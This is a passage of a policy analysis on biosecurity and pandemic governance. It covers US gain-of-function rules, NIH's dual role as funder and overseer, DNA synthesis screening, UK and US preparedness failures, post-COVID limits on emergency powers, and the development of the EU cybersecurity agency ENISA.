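### Rules for experiments

The select agent rules control who may hold a pathogen but leave registered scientists fairly free to choose their experiments. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts the government set up in 2004, asked the journals to withhold the details that would let others repeat the work. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, and Anthony Fauci, who ran its infectious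 disease institute, publicly defended the research as worth the risk.

Flu researchers voluntarily suspended similar work. In March 2012 the board accepted revised versions of the papers, and the government told its agencies to review the research they funded on 15 pathogens and toxins for seven kinds of dangerous result. An expert panel created as a result of biodefence policy had pressed for a limit, and the largest civilian funder of biodefence research had resisted. The new policy left the reviews to the funders.

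Accidents at the CDC reopened the argument in 2014, when the agency disclosed that it might have exposed staff to live anthrax and had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, helped organise a group of scientists who wanted a proper risk assessment before any more experiments that could create a pandemic pathogen. A rival group, Scientists for Science, answered that laboratories could do the work safely under existing rules. That October the Obama administration paused new funding for gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. Reason (2025) points out that fear of a laboratory accident starting a pandemic was mainstream before arguments about the origin of COVID-19 divided people by party.

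The pause ended in 2017, when HHS set up a committee to review proposals for research that might create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. NIH staff chose which proposals to send to the committee, and sent only a handful. The advisory board later recommended a wider definition of the research that needed review, and a 2024 policy adopted much of its advice. That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

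On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and ordered a replacement policy. The White House argued in *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) that researchers had used subjective readings of earlier policies to evade oversight. NIH withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy. By 9 May no other agency had told institutions what to do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The order set a 120-day deadline for the new policy, which the White House missed by more than ten months.

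The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), released in late July, bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven results, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. A single government-wide board must first review any project that might produce such a result. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy, and each year the board may audit up to a quarter of the proposals declared outside it. Researchers and universities that violate the policy can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that earlier policies applied to a limited list of pathogens, while this one covers research based on its possible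 consequences.

The ban's seven categories match those of the 2012 review policy almost word for word, so expert work shaped its wording. But the political push came from an administration and a party angry about COVID-19, and many of the experts disliked the outcome.

虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, quotes several experts on the new US rules for high-risk pathogen research. Lipsitch, who has argued for tighter rules for over a decade, thought the policy was so uncertain that it could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to scare people away from all infectious disease research. About half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

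ASM objected that the banned categories were too broad and would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in facilities and training instead of risking a ban. This is close to what critics of resilience fear, because a profession that grew on defence money proposed more of it as the alternative to a restriction. ASM may still have been right, since a ban that stops tuberculosis research may cause more deaths than it prevents.

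The policy was only partly in force in late 2026. Agencies had until mid-October to set up the review board and until mid-November to publish guidance, and universities had until January 2027 to create their own review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies have finished their part.

### The funder as overseer

NIH paid for much of the disputed research and also decided which projects needed extra scrutiny. Critics such as Richard Ebright, a chemist at Rutgers University, consider this a clear conflict of interest. NIH exists to advance medical research, its staff have often worked in the fields they fund, and stopping a project can look like admitting they should never have approved it. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, has proposed an independent board with power over such grants.

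Critics most often cite NIH's grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH staff decided that the work fell outside the 2014 pause. In 2023 the HHS inspector general found that NIH had not monitored the grant effectively or dealt with problems in time.

Defenders of the arrangement reply that only the funders had the necessary expertise. A reviewer has to understand virology well enough to predict what an experiment might produce, and NIH was the only civilian agency that employed many people who did. A funder also sees the plan before the work begins, when it is easy to change, and can enforce its decision by withholding money.

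This was probably true in 2012, but largely because of where the government had spent its money. Congress had faced the same problem with nuclear power, when the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted reactors and regulated them. In 1974 Congress split the commission in two and moved the regulatory staff to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A government that is willing to move its experts can likewise give the power to regulate to an agency other than their current employer. A funder also has little influence over companies that do not want grants, and that limit is harder to remove.

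The 2026 policy only partly separates safety oversight from funding. The funding agencies set up the supposedly independent board, receive its recommendations and still make the funding decision. NIH also continues to write safety policy for the field it funds. In August 2026, NIH (2026) published draft rules on biosafety that are broader and cover research involving any biological hazard.

NIH's leadership has changed more. Collins, as director in 2011, defended the bird flu experiments in the *Washington Post*, whereas the current director, Jay Bhattacharya, defended the ban in the *Wall Street Journal*. The president's office must also approve every agency's plan for carrying out the policy. NIH in 2026 is hard to describe as captured by scientists, because its leaders are restricting them against their wishes. Political control is a better description, and a later president could use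 it to loosen the rules again.

### Screening synthetic DNA

The government can also intervene through companies that make DNA to order. A customer sends a genetic sequence as text, and the company manufactures the molecule. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how companies came to check these orders. Software compares the sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, an employee examines it and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want the material. Companies can report suspicious orders to the FBI.

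The industry began screening on its own initiative. After the anthrax letters, Blue Heron Biotech agreed to test screening software. In 2006 it joined six other companies in a consortium that wanted to establish common practices and influence regulation. The companies were worried about a recent law that made synthesising the smallpox virus a serious crime and defined the virus so broadly that suppliers feared breaking the law by accident.

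In December 2006 the advisory board that later reviewed the bird flu papers recommended common, mandatory screening standards, and advised the government to tie research funding to the use of suppliers that complied. A working group of federal agencies chose voluntary guidance instead, because it would be easier to update than legislation and would not require the government to build the regulatory infrastructure it lacked. HHS published the guidance in 2010.

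The funding condition came in April 2024, more than 17 years after the board had proposed it. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had called for it because of concern that AI could help people design or obtain biological weapons. From April 2025, researchers with federal money were supposed to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* gives an estimate that federally funded bodies make up about three-quarters of US customers, so the condition could reach most of the market without a new law.

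The Trump administration kept the idea of screening synthetic DNA orders but replaced the rules. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for all institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and for enforcement to replace voluntary attestation. It also proposed that suppliers share information about possibly malicious customers. The new policy was released on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, suppliers had mostly certified their own compliance until then, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, will now verify the screening tools. Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

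In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*, two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, welcome the policy's verification and penalties. They object that it excludes privately funded laboratories and individuals, that a later administration can revise it, and that NIST's work depends on its budget.

Only Congress can close those gaps. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, it would require every supplier selling to US customers to screen orders, with audits and adversarial tests to check that they do. The House has a similar bill, H.R. 10197. Neither had passed by mid-November, when the NTI paper urged the sponsors to merge them and aim for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January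 2027.

Many suppliers want the law to make screening compulsory. Firms that screen orders pay for software and staff, which puts them at a disadvantage against competitors that don't. A universal rule would remove that disadvantage and bring more customers to firms that sell screening services. Of all the biosecurity measures, this is the closest to the "carrots buy sticks" pattern in climate policy, because voluntary screening gave companies a reason to support compulsory screening, although they began screening largely without subsidies.

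Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, want the government to enlarge that group with tax incentives and export finance. They also warn of regulatory capture, because large suppliers can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. To counter this, they propose that NIST publish clear standards and that more firms offer screening, so that small suppliers need not build their own systems.

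They count three federal actions on DNA screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 since 2022. Most of the 18 are reports, letters and bills that have not become law, so the count overstates how much the government did. It does show that politicians became interested after the pandemic, while AI was improving rapidly. Biodefence experts had made a workable proposal long before that, but politicians became interested in it only when other events made it attractive. The government's capacity to carry it out is also less secure than the number of bills suggests. Mehta and Hopkins report that cuts to staff and budgets have stalled important biosecurity work at HHS.

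### From DNA suppliers to AI developers

Biosecurity experts have influenced how AI companies behave. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Those tests depend on people who know what a novice would find difficult. But the companies chose to add the safeguards. Most such risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, for example, requires large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons, but it does not let the state block a model.

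The federal government has applied its binding biosecurity rules to areas other than AI. The AI Action Plan warned that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens and other biomolecules". It proposed enforceable requirements for the DNA trade, but only government evaluations for advanced AI models, which do not stop a release. The July 2026 research policy similarly keeps purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, eligible for federal money unless it involves a foreign institution or person on a list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that a group of agencies will monitor how AI and biology combine, but that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects.

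AI companies support rules for DNA suppliers. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories of a June 2026 letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory, alongside leaders of companies that make the DNA. The request is sensible, since screening works whichever AI model an attacker has used. It also costs AI developers nothing and doesn't restrict their products. Kapoor and Narayanan would count the lack of restrictions as a success, because they recommend DNA screening as an alternative to restricting models.

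Biden's 2023 order contained both kinds of measure, which allows a direct comparison. Besides the DNA funding condition, it required companies training the largest AI models to report their plans and safety test results to the government. The computing power threshold for reporting was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because of biosecurity concerns. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The reporting duty ended, but his administration rebuilt the DNA condition with stronger enforcement. DNA suppliers had been screening orders for two decades, and many wanted their competitors to do the same. The reporting duty was just over a year old and had no comparable group of companies supporting it.

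## Pandemic preparedness before and after COVID-19

Biodefence rules deal with germs that people store, alter or order from a supplier. Most pandemics start when an animal virus infects a person, and governments prepare for them mainly with surveillance, stockpiles and emergency plans. In 2019 the United States and the United Kingdom looked like the world's two best-prepared countries. COVID-19 then killed more than a million Americans and over 225,000 people in the UK.

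### High scores and high death rates

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index. It gives 195 countries a score out of 100 for how well they can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, while the average was just over 40, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*.

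At the launch of the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) warned that even rich countries had serious gaps. The GHS Index's *United States* gave the country 100 points for emergency planning and 0 for exercising the plans. But the country's top ranking was easier to repeat than these caveats, and Crosswalk's *U.S. Is Best-Prepared Country to Handle a Pandemic, 2019 Study Finds* (2020) quotes President Trump telling a White House briefing, "we're rated No. 1."

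Researchers disagree about whether the scores measured anything useful. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) found in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* that by July 2020 countries with higher scores tended to report slightly more deaths per million people. The share of the population over 65 predicted the death rate much better than the score did.

Comparisons of reported deaths are biased against countries with high preparedness scores, which tend to have older populations and to count their deaths more completely. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimates that up to the end of 2021 official figures captured about 75 per cent of COVID-19 deaths in high-income countries and 9 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. The results also depend on the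 date of the comparison. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in the larger EU countries and the UK, high scores were associated with more deaths early in the pandemic but fewer by July 2021.

Studies that correct for age and under-reporting still reach different results. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) examined 177 countries up to September 2021 and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues found that a 10 per cent higher score went with a death rate about 16 per cent lower in the first 100 days and 10 per cent lower by day 300, although the later figure was barely distinguishable from no effect. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) had also linked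 preparedness to lower mortality. Both favourable studies include researchers who work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which co-founded the index.

Bollyky's team and Ledesma's took their estimates of infections and deaths from the same institute, and both adjusted for national income. Bollyky and colleagues covered a longer period and adjusted for many more factors, including altitude, season, smoking and body weight, which may explain much of the difference in their results. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 59 countries and found that those with high scores on the index had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The link was weaker among advanced economies alone and among emerging economies alone, so the index may mostly identify countries that are rich and well governed.

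Even researchers who defend the index cannot use it to explain the American result. In *Why Did the Best Prepared Country in the World Fare So Poorly* (2023), Nuzzo and Ledesma call the United States a clear outlier among highly prepared countries. Trust may partly explain the result. Bollyky and colleagues found fewer infections where people trusted their government and, especially, one another. They estimate that if the link is causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 40 per cent of infections.

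### How British planning narrowed to influenza

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which has the power to demand documents and sworn testimony, gives the best account of what went wrong inside a highly ranked country. Its chair, Hallett (2024), concluded in *Module 1 report* that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

The government's 2019 risk assessment contained two scenarios for a serious outbreak, one in which pandemic influenza killed 820,000 people and another in which a new infectious disease killed 200. The health department had based the smaller figure on SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. Its expert committee had said that another such outbreak was likely but that nobody could yet estimate anything beyond that. Planners dropped the caveat and assumed that a plan for influenza would work for any pandemic.

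Influenza was a reasonable priority, since Hallett accepts that it was, and still is, the largest predictable threat from disease. But planners assumed influenza would spread, so they prepared to cope with the sick and the dead and gave little thought to stopping transmission. Public Health England, the agency responsible for controlling outbreaks, had plans to test and trace only a few hundred people.

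Scientific advisers might have pointed this out, but officials decided what to ask them. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the government's advisory group for new respiratory viruses, told the inquiry that assigned tasks filled the group's agendas and left no time for the unexpected. Jonathan Van-Tam, who had chaired the group, thought this was proper because an advisory committee's job is to answer the questions it is given. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, wanted advisers to spend about a fifth of their time on questions the government had not asked. He also said he would have been very surprised if a committee had proposed studying lockdowns without a request from a senior politician.

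Many witnesses, including the former prime minister David Cameron, blamed "groupthink". Two rejected that explanation, and Hallett notes that the word only describes an outcome. The way officials commissioned advice explains more. A government that asks its experts only about influenza will learn a lot about influenza and little about anything else. An AI agency whose ministers ask only about cyberattacks could likewise learn little about other risks.

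The index probably didn't cause any of this, since its high ranking of Britain confirmed what officials already believed. It appeared about two months before the first reports from Wuhan, and a 2018 government strategy had already described Britain's capabilities as "world-leading". Matt Hancock, who became health secretary that year, told the inquiry that he had been assured the UK was among the best-placed countries in the world.

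### What became of the lessons of Exercise Cygnus

Officials also had warning that the plans were inadequate. In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic. The organisers drew 22 detailed lessons from it and concluded that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. Hospitals and care homes, for example, had no way to expand quickly.

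A committee of ministers discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017 and had officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board. The committee never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while civil servants prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete.

Two former ministers told the inquiry that the Brexit work had helped, because the government recruited about 15,000 people whom it could redeploy when COVID-19 arrived. But the board was already behind schedule before the Brexit work took over, and officials had complained in 2017 that the health department was not giving it enough staff. The staff shortage is hard to separate from complacency, since ministers decide what to staff. The clearest sign of complacency is Hancock's testimony that he had found the board's existence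 "reassuring" because it meant that a body with resources was dealing with the problem.

Secrecy made the neglect easier. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only after another organisation went to court in 2020. Care home companies and the Royal College of Nursing could not learn from the findings either. The government had kept its evidence from the groups that would have suffered most from the gaps and were most likely to use it to demand action. Hallett wants governments to publish the results of every exercise within three months and a plan of action within six.

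Cygnus did lead to one piece of legislation, a draft bill of emergency powers for an influenza pandemic. The readiness board finished the bill, and the government drew on it for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. Preparation therefore made legislation faster, as the capacity-building argument predicts. However, the powers covered only the response to an outbreak, such as registering retired doctors and detaining infectious people, and did not address its source.

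Countries that had suffered a real outbreak learned more from it than Britain learned from a simulation. South Korea had an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in its hospitals in 2015. It then built isolation rooms and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly, and gave investigators wider legal powers to trace contacts. It used all of these within weeks of the first COVID-19 cases.

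After Public Health England failed during the pandemic, ministers announced in August 2020, before any inquiry had begun, that they would abolish it. A new agency took over its work on infectious disease the following year.

### American legislatures take powers back

In the United States, governors and health officials closed businesses, ordered people to wear masks and required some to be vaccinated. State legislators responded by changing the laws on emergency health powers. The Center for Public Health Law Research (2023) at Temple University counted 1,531 state bills on these powers between January 2021 and May 2022, of which 191 became law. Twenty-five states passed 65 laws limiting emergency authority, and 12 states passed 17 laws strengthening public health powers.

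An earlier analysis by the Center for Public Health Law Research (2022) found that 21 states had limited emergency orders by state officials. Seventeen of them restricted both the governor and the state's health officials, and 14 restricted local officials as well. Utah set a time limit on emergencies, North Dakota made health officers seek approval from elected officials, and Tennessee barred its governor and health officials from requiring COVID-19 vaccination.

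A Kaiser Health News review, carried by Medical Xpress (2021), found that new laws in at least 16 states had limited health officials' power to order masks, quarantine or isolation. Quarantine is one of the oldest methods of controlling disease, and officials also use it against measles and tuberculosis. The Network for Public Health Law's *State Laws Limiting Public Health Protections* (2022) warned that many of the new laws would hamper everyday public health work as well as the response to the next pandemic.

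Most accounts attribute the state laws limiting public health officials' authority to a backlash. Route Fifty's *These 8 States Passed Legislation to Limit Public Health Officials’ Authority* (2021) describes a report by two public health organisations that traced the laws to legislators' anger over pandemic measures. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes model bills for state legislators, circulated one on emergency powers. But the states that restricted emergency powers in the first half of 2021 included New York and New Jersey, where Democrats controlled the legislature, according to Route Fifty's *The States With New Restrictions on Public Health Emergency Powers* (2021). Some legislators may have objected to a governor ruling by decree for a year, whatever the decrees contained.

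These explanations rest on timing and on what legislators said. A better test would compare states that had strict orders with states that had lenient ones, to see whether the strict states lost more authority. Partisanship would complicate the comparison, because Republican states often had looser orders but still passed many of the limits.

The CDC also lost authority in court. It had used a 1944 law against the spread of disease between states to ban evictions. In August 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had almost certainly exceeded its powers, and interpreted the law as covering measures aimed directly at infection, such as fumigation. The ban affected millions of landlords and tenants who had little to do with disease control. An AI agency that shut down a popular service in an emergency would take a similar risk, because it would give millions of users a reason to oppose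 its powers.

### Cuts to American preparedness

In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services cancelled about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants to state and local health departments, arguing that the pandemic was over. The grants had funded disease tracking, laboratories and vaccination. In August the department wound down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. By then the White House pandemic office, which Congress had created in 2022, had almost no staff. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026.

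The governments that received the grants were their main defenders. Twenty-three states and the District of Columbia sued, and a federal judge ordered the department to restore the money to the states that sued. The capacity-building argument predicts this kind of constituency, and the states won, at least for a time. But the constituency was partisan, since every state in the lawsuit had a Democratic governor or attorney general. After COVID-19, public health no longer had the broad support that Carpenter's successful agencies relied on. The states were also defending their own budgets, which is easier than campaigning for new restrictions on others.

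### New health powers in Europe

The pandemic also gave European institutions more authority. In September 2021 the European Commission created the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA), a department that identifies threats and arranges the development, purchase and stockpiling of vaccines and other medical supplies. A 2022 regulation on serious cross-border health threats requires EU countries to draw up preparedness plans, which the EU's disease control agency assesses, and to report on them every three years. The Commission can now also declare an EU-wide health emergency.

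The Commission proposed that regulation in November 2020, before HERA existed, so HERA did not bring it about. The disease control agency is more likely to have helped, because it had operated since 2005 and the regulation gave it more to do. COVID-19 was probably the main cause of both changes. EU institutions may have avoided a backlash like the American one partly because national governments had ordered the lockdowns, so voters had less reason to resent the EU. The new duties also require governments to prepare, but do not restrict any activity that could start a pandemic.

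The backlash did affect international law. On 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. Negotiators included a clause stating that the agreement gives WHO no authority to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination. Countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that result from them. They now aim to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

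Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reports that one of the agreement's architects expressed concern about the delay. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush. In September 2026, delegations were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential.

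### Limits on the sources of pandemics

Preparedness experts know where pandemics come from, but their recommendations typically concern how governments prepare for them. Hallett's report explains that contact with infected animals causes most new human diseases, and that more biological laboratories mean more chances of a leak. In keeping with her task of examining Britain's readiness, all ten of her recommendations concern how governments plan, advise and practise. The Pandemic Agreement asks countries to plan against the spread of disease from animals to people, as far as their capacities allow, but does not ban any market or trade. In April 2021, WHO and two other international bodies called on governments to suspend the sale of live wild mammals in food markets, but had no power to require it.

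China imposed the largest restriction on the wildlife trade. During the 2003 SARS outbreak it banned the sale of many wild animals, but lifted most of the ban within months. In February 2020 its legislature banned trading and eating most wild land animals, while still allowing their use for fur and medicine. The timing suggests that the outbreak itself drove the decision. Controls on laboratory research have also tightened, though in the United States this was due more to anger about COVID-19 than to preparedness officials.

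The CDC is the best example of a preparedness agency restricting a source of disease. In 2003 people in the American Midwest caught mpox from pet prairie dogs, which had picked it up from rodents imported from Ghana. Investigators traced the shipment, and within weeks the CDC and the FDA banned imports of African rodents and restricted the sale of prairie dogs. In January 2004 the CDC also banned imports of civets, which scientists suspected of carrying SARS.

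The CDC could act so quickly because it had the investigators and the legal authority, and because exotic pet dealers were a small industry with little political influence. The FDA lifted the prairie dog restrictions in 2008, but the ban on importing African rodents remains in force under the same 1944 law that the CDC later used to stop evictions.

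## The EU cybersecurity agency, from adviser to part of a regulatory system

Unlike the CDC, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began in 2004 with no power over companies, and it still cannot give them orders. But since September 2026 manufacturers have had to report certain security failures to it, and from December 2027 national authorities will be able to order insecure products off the market.

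### From temporary adviser to permanent agency

The EU founded ENISA with a five-year mandate and based it on Crete. Seatzu and Carrillo Santarelli note that it began as an advisory body rather than a monitoring agency. It had about 50 staff and €6 million in 2005, according to *ENISA* (2025), a study by the think tank Interface. A 2007 evaluation found that it needed at least 100 staff, a number it did not reach until 2021. Also in 2007, Viviane Reding, the EU commissioner responsible, proposed folding ENISA into a new telecoms regulator. Governments and the European Parliament refused to create that regulator and extended ENISA's temporary mandate instead.

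The EU's first general cybersecurity law was the 2016 directive on network and information security, known as NIS. It required operators of essential services in seven sectors, including energy, banking and transport, to protect their systems and report serious incidents to national authorities or national computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs). These teams help organisations under attack. ENISA, which then had 84 staff and a budget of around €11 million a year, ran the secretariat for a new network of CSIRTs.

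The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 made ENISA a permanent agency. It also gave ENISA the job of drafting certification schemes for digital products and services and helping governments coordinate during large attacks. ENISA's budget rose by about €5 million that year and by almost as much in 2020, when the agency also gained 19 posts.

NIS2, the 2022 directive that replaced NIS, covered many more sectors and carried large fines. It also gave ENISA the new tasks of maintaining a European database of software vulnerabilities and reporting every two years on the state of EU cybersecurity. By 2023 the agency had 113 staff and €44 million in funding, of which €15 million paid for a temporary programme that governments had requested after Russia invaded Ukraine. That year the programme provided 185 simulated break-ins to test defences, 54 exercises, and help with incidents in 16 countries.

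Both directives mainly bind the organisations that attackers target, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 binds the companies that make hardware and software, from baby monitors to computer programs. From December 2027 these companies must design products securely and fix vulnerabilities for as long as they support the product, or face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover. The capacity-building argument predicts a similar step for AI, from protecting likely victims to restricting developers. The Act came eight years after the first directive and 20 years after ENISA's founding.

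### How a report moves through the system

The reporting duties started before the rest of the act. A manufacturer must report any severe incident that affects the security of its product and any actively exploited vulnerability. The act, as quoted in *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026), defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one for which there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission.

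According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities via the Single Reporting* (2026), a manufacturer must send an early warning through an online platform within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability or an incident. Within 72 hours, it must add general information and a first assessment. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour notification for an incident.

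Each report goes to ENISA and to one national CSIRT, usually in the country where the manufacturer has its main base. That CSIRT passes the report on to the CSIRTs of the other countries where the product is sold. It can delay this in exceptional circumstances, for example if sharing the report more widely would help attackers before a fix exists. In the most sensitive cases, ENISA at first receives only basic facts about the product and the type of attack.

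National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of toys and appliances, can order a company to withdraw a product, but ENISA and the CSIRTs cannot. CSIRTs must give these authorities the information they need from the reports. An authority that finds a product in breach can require a fix and, if the company does not comply, restrict sales, withdraw the product or recall it. If national authorities fail to deal with a serious risk, the European Commission can impose the same measures across the EU, and may ask ENISA for a technical analysis first. ENISA can also use the reports to propose coordinated inspections of a product category. Monitoring data therefore has a legal route to enforcement, which PulseNet's data lacked for most foods before 2011.

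These powers to withdraw products do not apply until December 2027, so reports will accumulate for 15 months before an authority can use the act to remove a product. ENISA's reporting platform was not yet available on 3 September 2026, eight days before the duties began, but Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* on 14 September that it was running.

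The Commission has proposed a single entry point, run by ENISA, where a company could meet its reporting duties under several laws at once. The Council of the European Union's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed on a negotiating position for simplifying the rules on cyber reporting, data protection and privacy. If the single entry point becomes law, companies will file fewer reports and ENISA will see more of them.

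### A struggle for authority

Myriam Dunn Cavelty and Max Smeets (2023) used policy documents and interviews to study how ENISA became the EU's main cybersecurity agency. They found that it had particular trouble gaining epistemic authority, which an organisation has when others accept its knowledge as a reason to follow its advice. In March 2006 its staff included 35 temporary agents, most of them in their thirties. It was based in Crete, far from the people it was supposed to advise, and in 2013 it moved about a third of its staff to Athens. National agencies in countries such as France and Germany had more experts and better access to intelligence than ENISA.

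Dunn Cavelty and Smeets conclude that ENISA survived by establishing a specific role for itself, which was never guaranteed and works only as part of a larger system. Interface thinks that avoiding politics probably helped. Juhan Lepassaar, ENISA's executive director, describes it as a technical agency that draws up plans and does not apply political standards. Carpenter describes American agencies that used their reputations to push through their own policies. ENISA instead made itself useful and accepted the tasks that legislators gave it, while asking for more money.

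ENISA does have outside supporters. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a technology industry association, backed a wider mandate for the agency as long as it respected the powers of member states. Most of the public demands on ENISA that Interface collected come from companies and business associations, which want guidance on EU law, sector-specific advice, training and closer contact with officials. None of the demands Interface lists is for powers to punish companies. An agency that helps firms comply can evidently win supporters, but ENISA's supporters want more help and have little reason to campaign for stricter rules.

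### Whether expertise or ambition came first

ENISA began as an advisory agency on Crete and became part of a regulatory system that can ban products. This could be because its expertise made regulation possible, or because the Commission wanted to regulate and enlarged the agency to help.

The order of events mostly supports the second explanation. The NIS directive passed when ENISA had fewer than 100 staff, and the agency's largest increases in money and posts came after the 2019 act gave it more work. Between 2019 and 2024 the EU adopted more than 300 legal acts that mention cybersecurity, yet only a few ENISA staff worked on policy development in 2023. The Commission also had its own reason to legislate. It can propose laws to stop differing national rules from obstructing trade within the EU, and it used that legal basis for ENISA itself.

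For comparison, the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, when the EU had no agency for AI, and set up its AI Office in 2024, when the law was nearly complete. The Commission was evidently willing to regulate a technical field before hiring the experts.

ENISA still influenced the details. In 2023 it had fewer than 25 exchanges with the Commission's digital department and the European Parliament about the Cyber Resilience Act, and it later said that the final text reflected its views. That is the agency's own assessment, but older evidence supports it. Under a 2009 telecoms law, network operators reported serious outages to national regulators, who sent yearly summaries to ENISA. The NIS directive applied a similar arrangement to power companies and banks, and the Cyber Resilience Act later extended reporting to manufacturers. The act also relies on the CSIRT network, which had been operating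 for years, so the EU did not have to build a way of handling the reports from scratch.

Attacks also contributed. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware disrupted British hospitals and companies across Europe, and four months later the Commission proposed making ENISA permanent. The Commission's ambition, helped by such events, probably explains why the laws exist, but the capacity that ENISA and the national teams had built better explains why the EU chose incident reporting and could start it less than two years after the act came into force.

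### Governments as the main brake

National governments have limited what ENISA can do more than companies have. The EU treaties leave national security to governments, and each has a vote on the agency's management board. Some do not want ENISA to deal directly with companies under attack in their countries. The Commission's original draft of the Cyber Resilience Act would have required manufacturers to report to ENISA, but governments insisted on a central role for their own computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs). Governments were reluctant to let an EU body gather details of unpatched flaws, which are valuable to spies as well as defenders.

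Certification has caused the longest dispute. ENISA's scheme for cloud services stalled because governments disagreed about whether it should protect European data from foreign laws, a question that technical expertise could not settle. Danish authorities suggested moving such disagreements from ENISA's working groups to a political forum.

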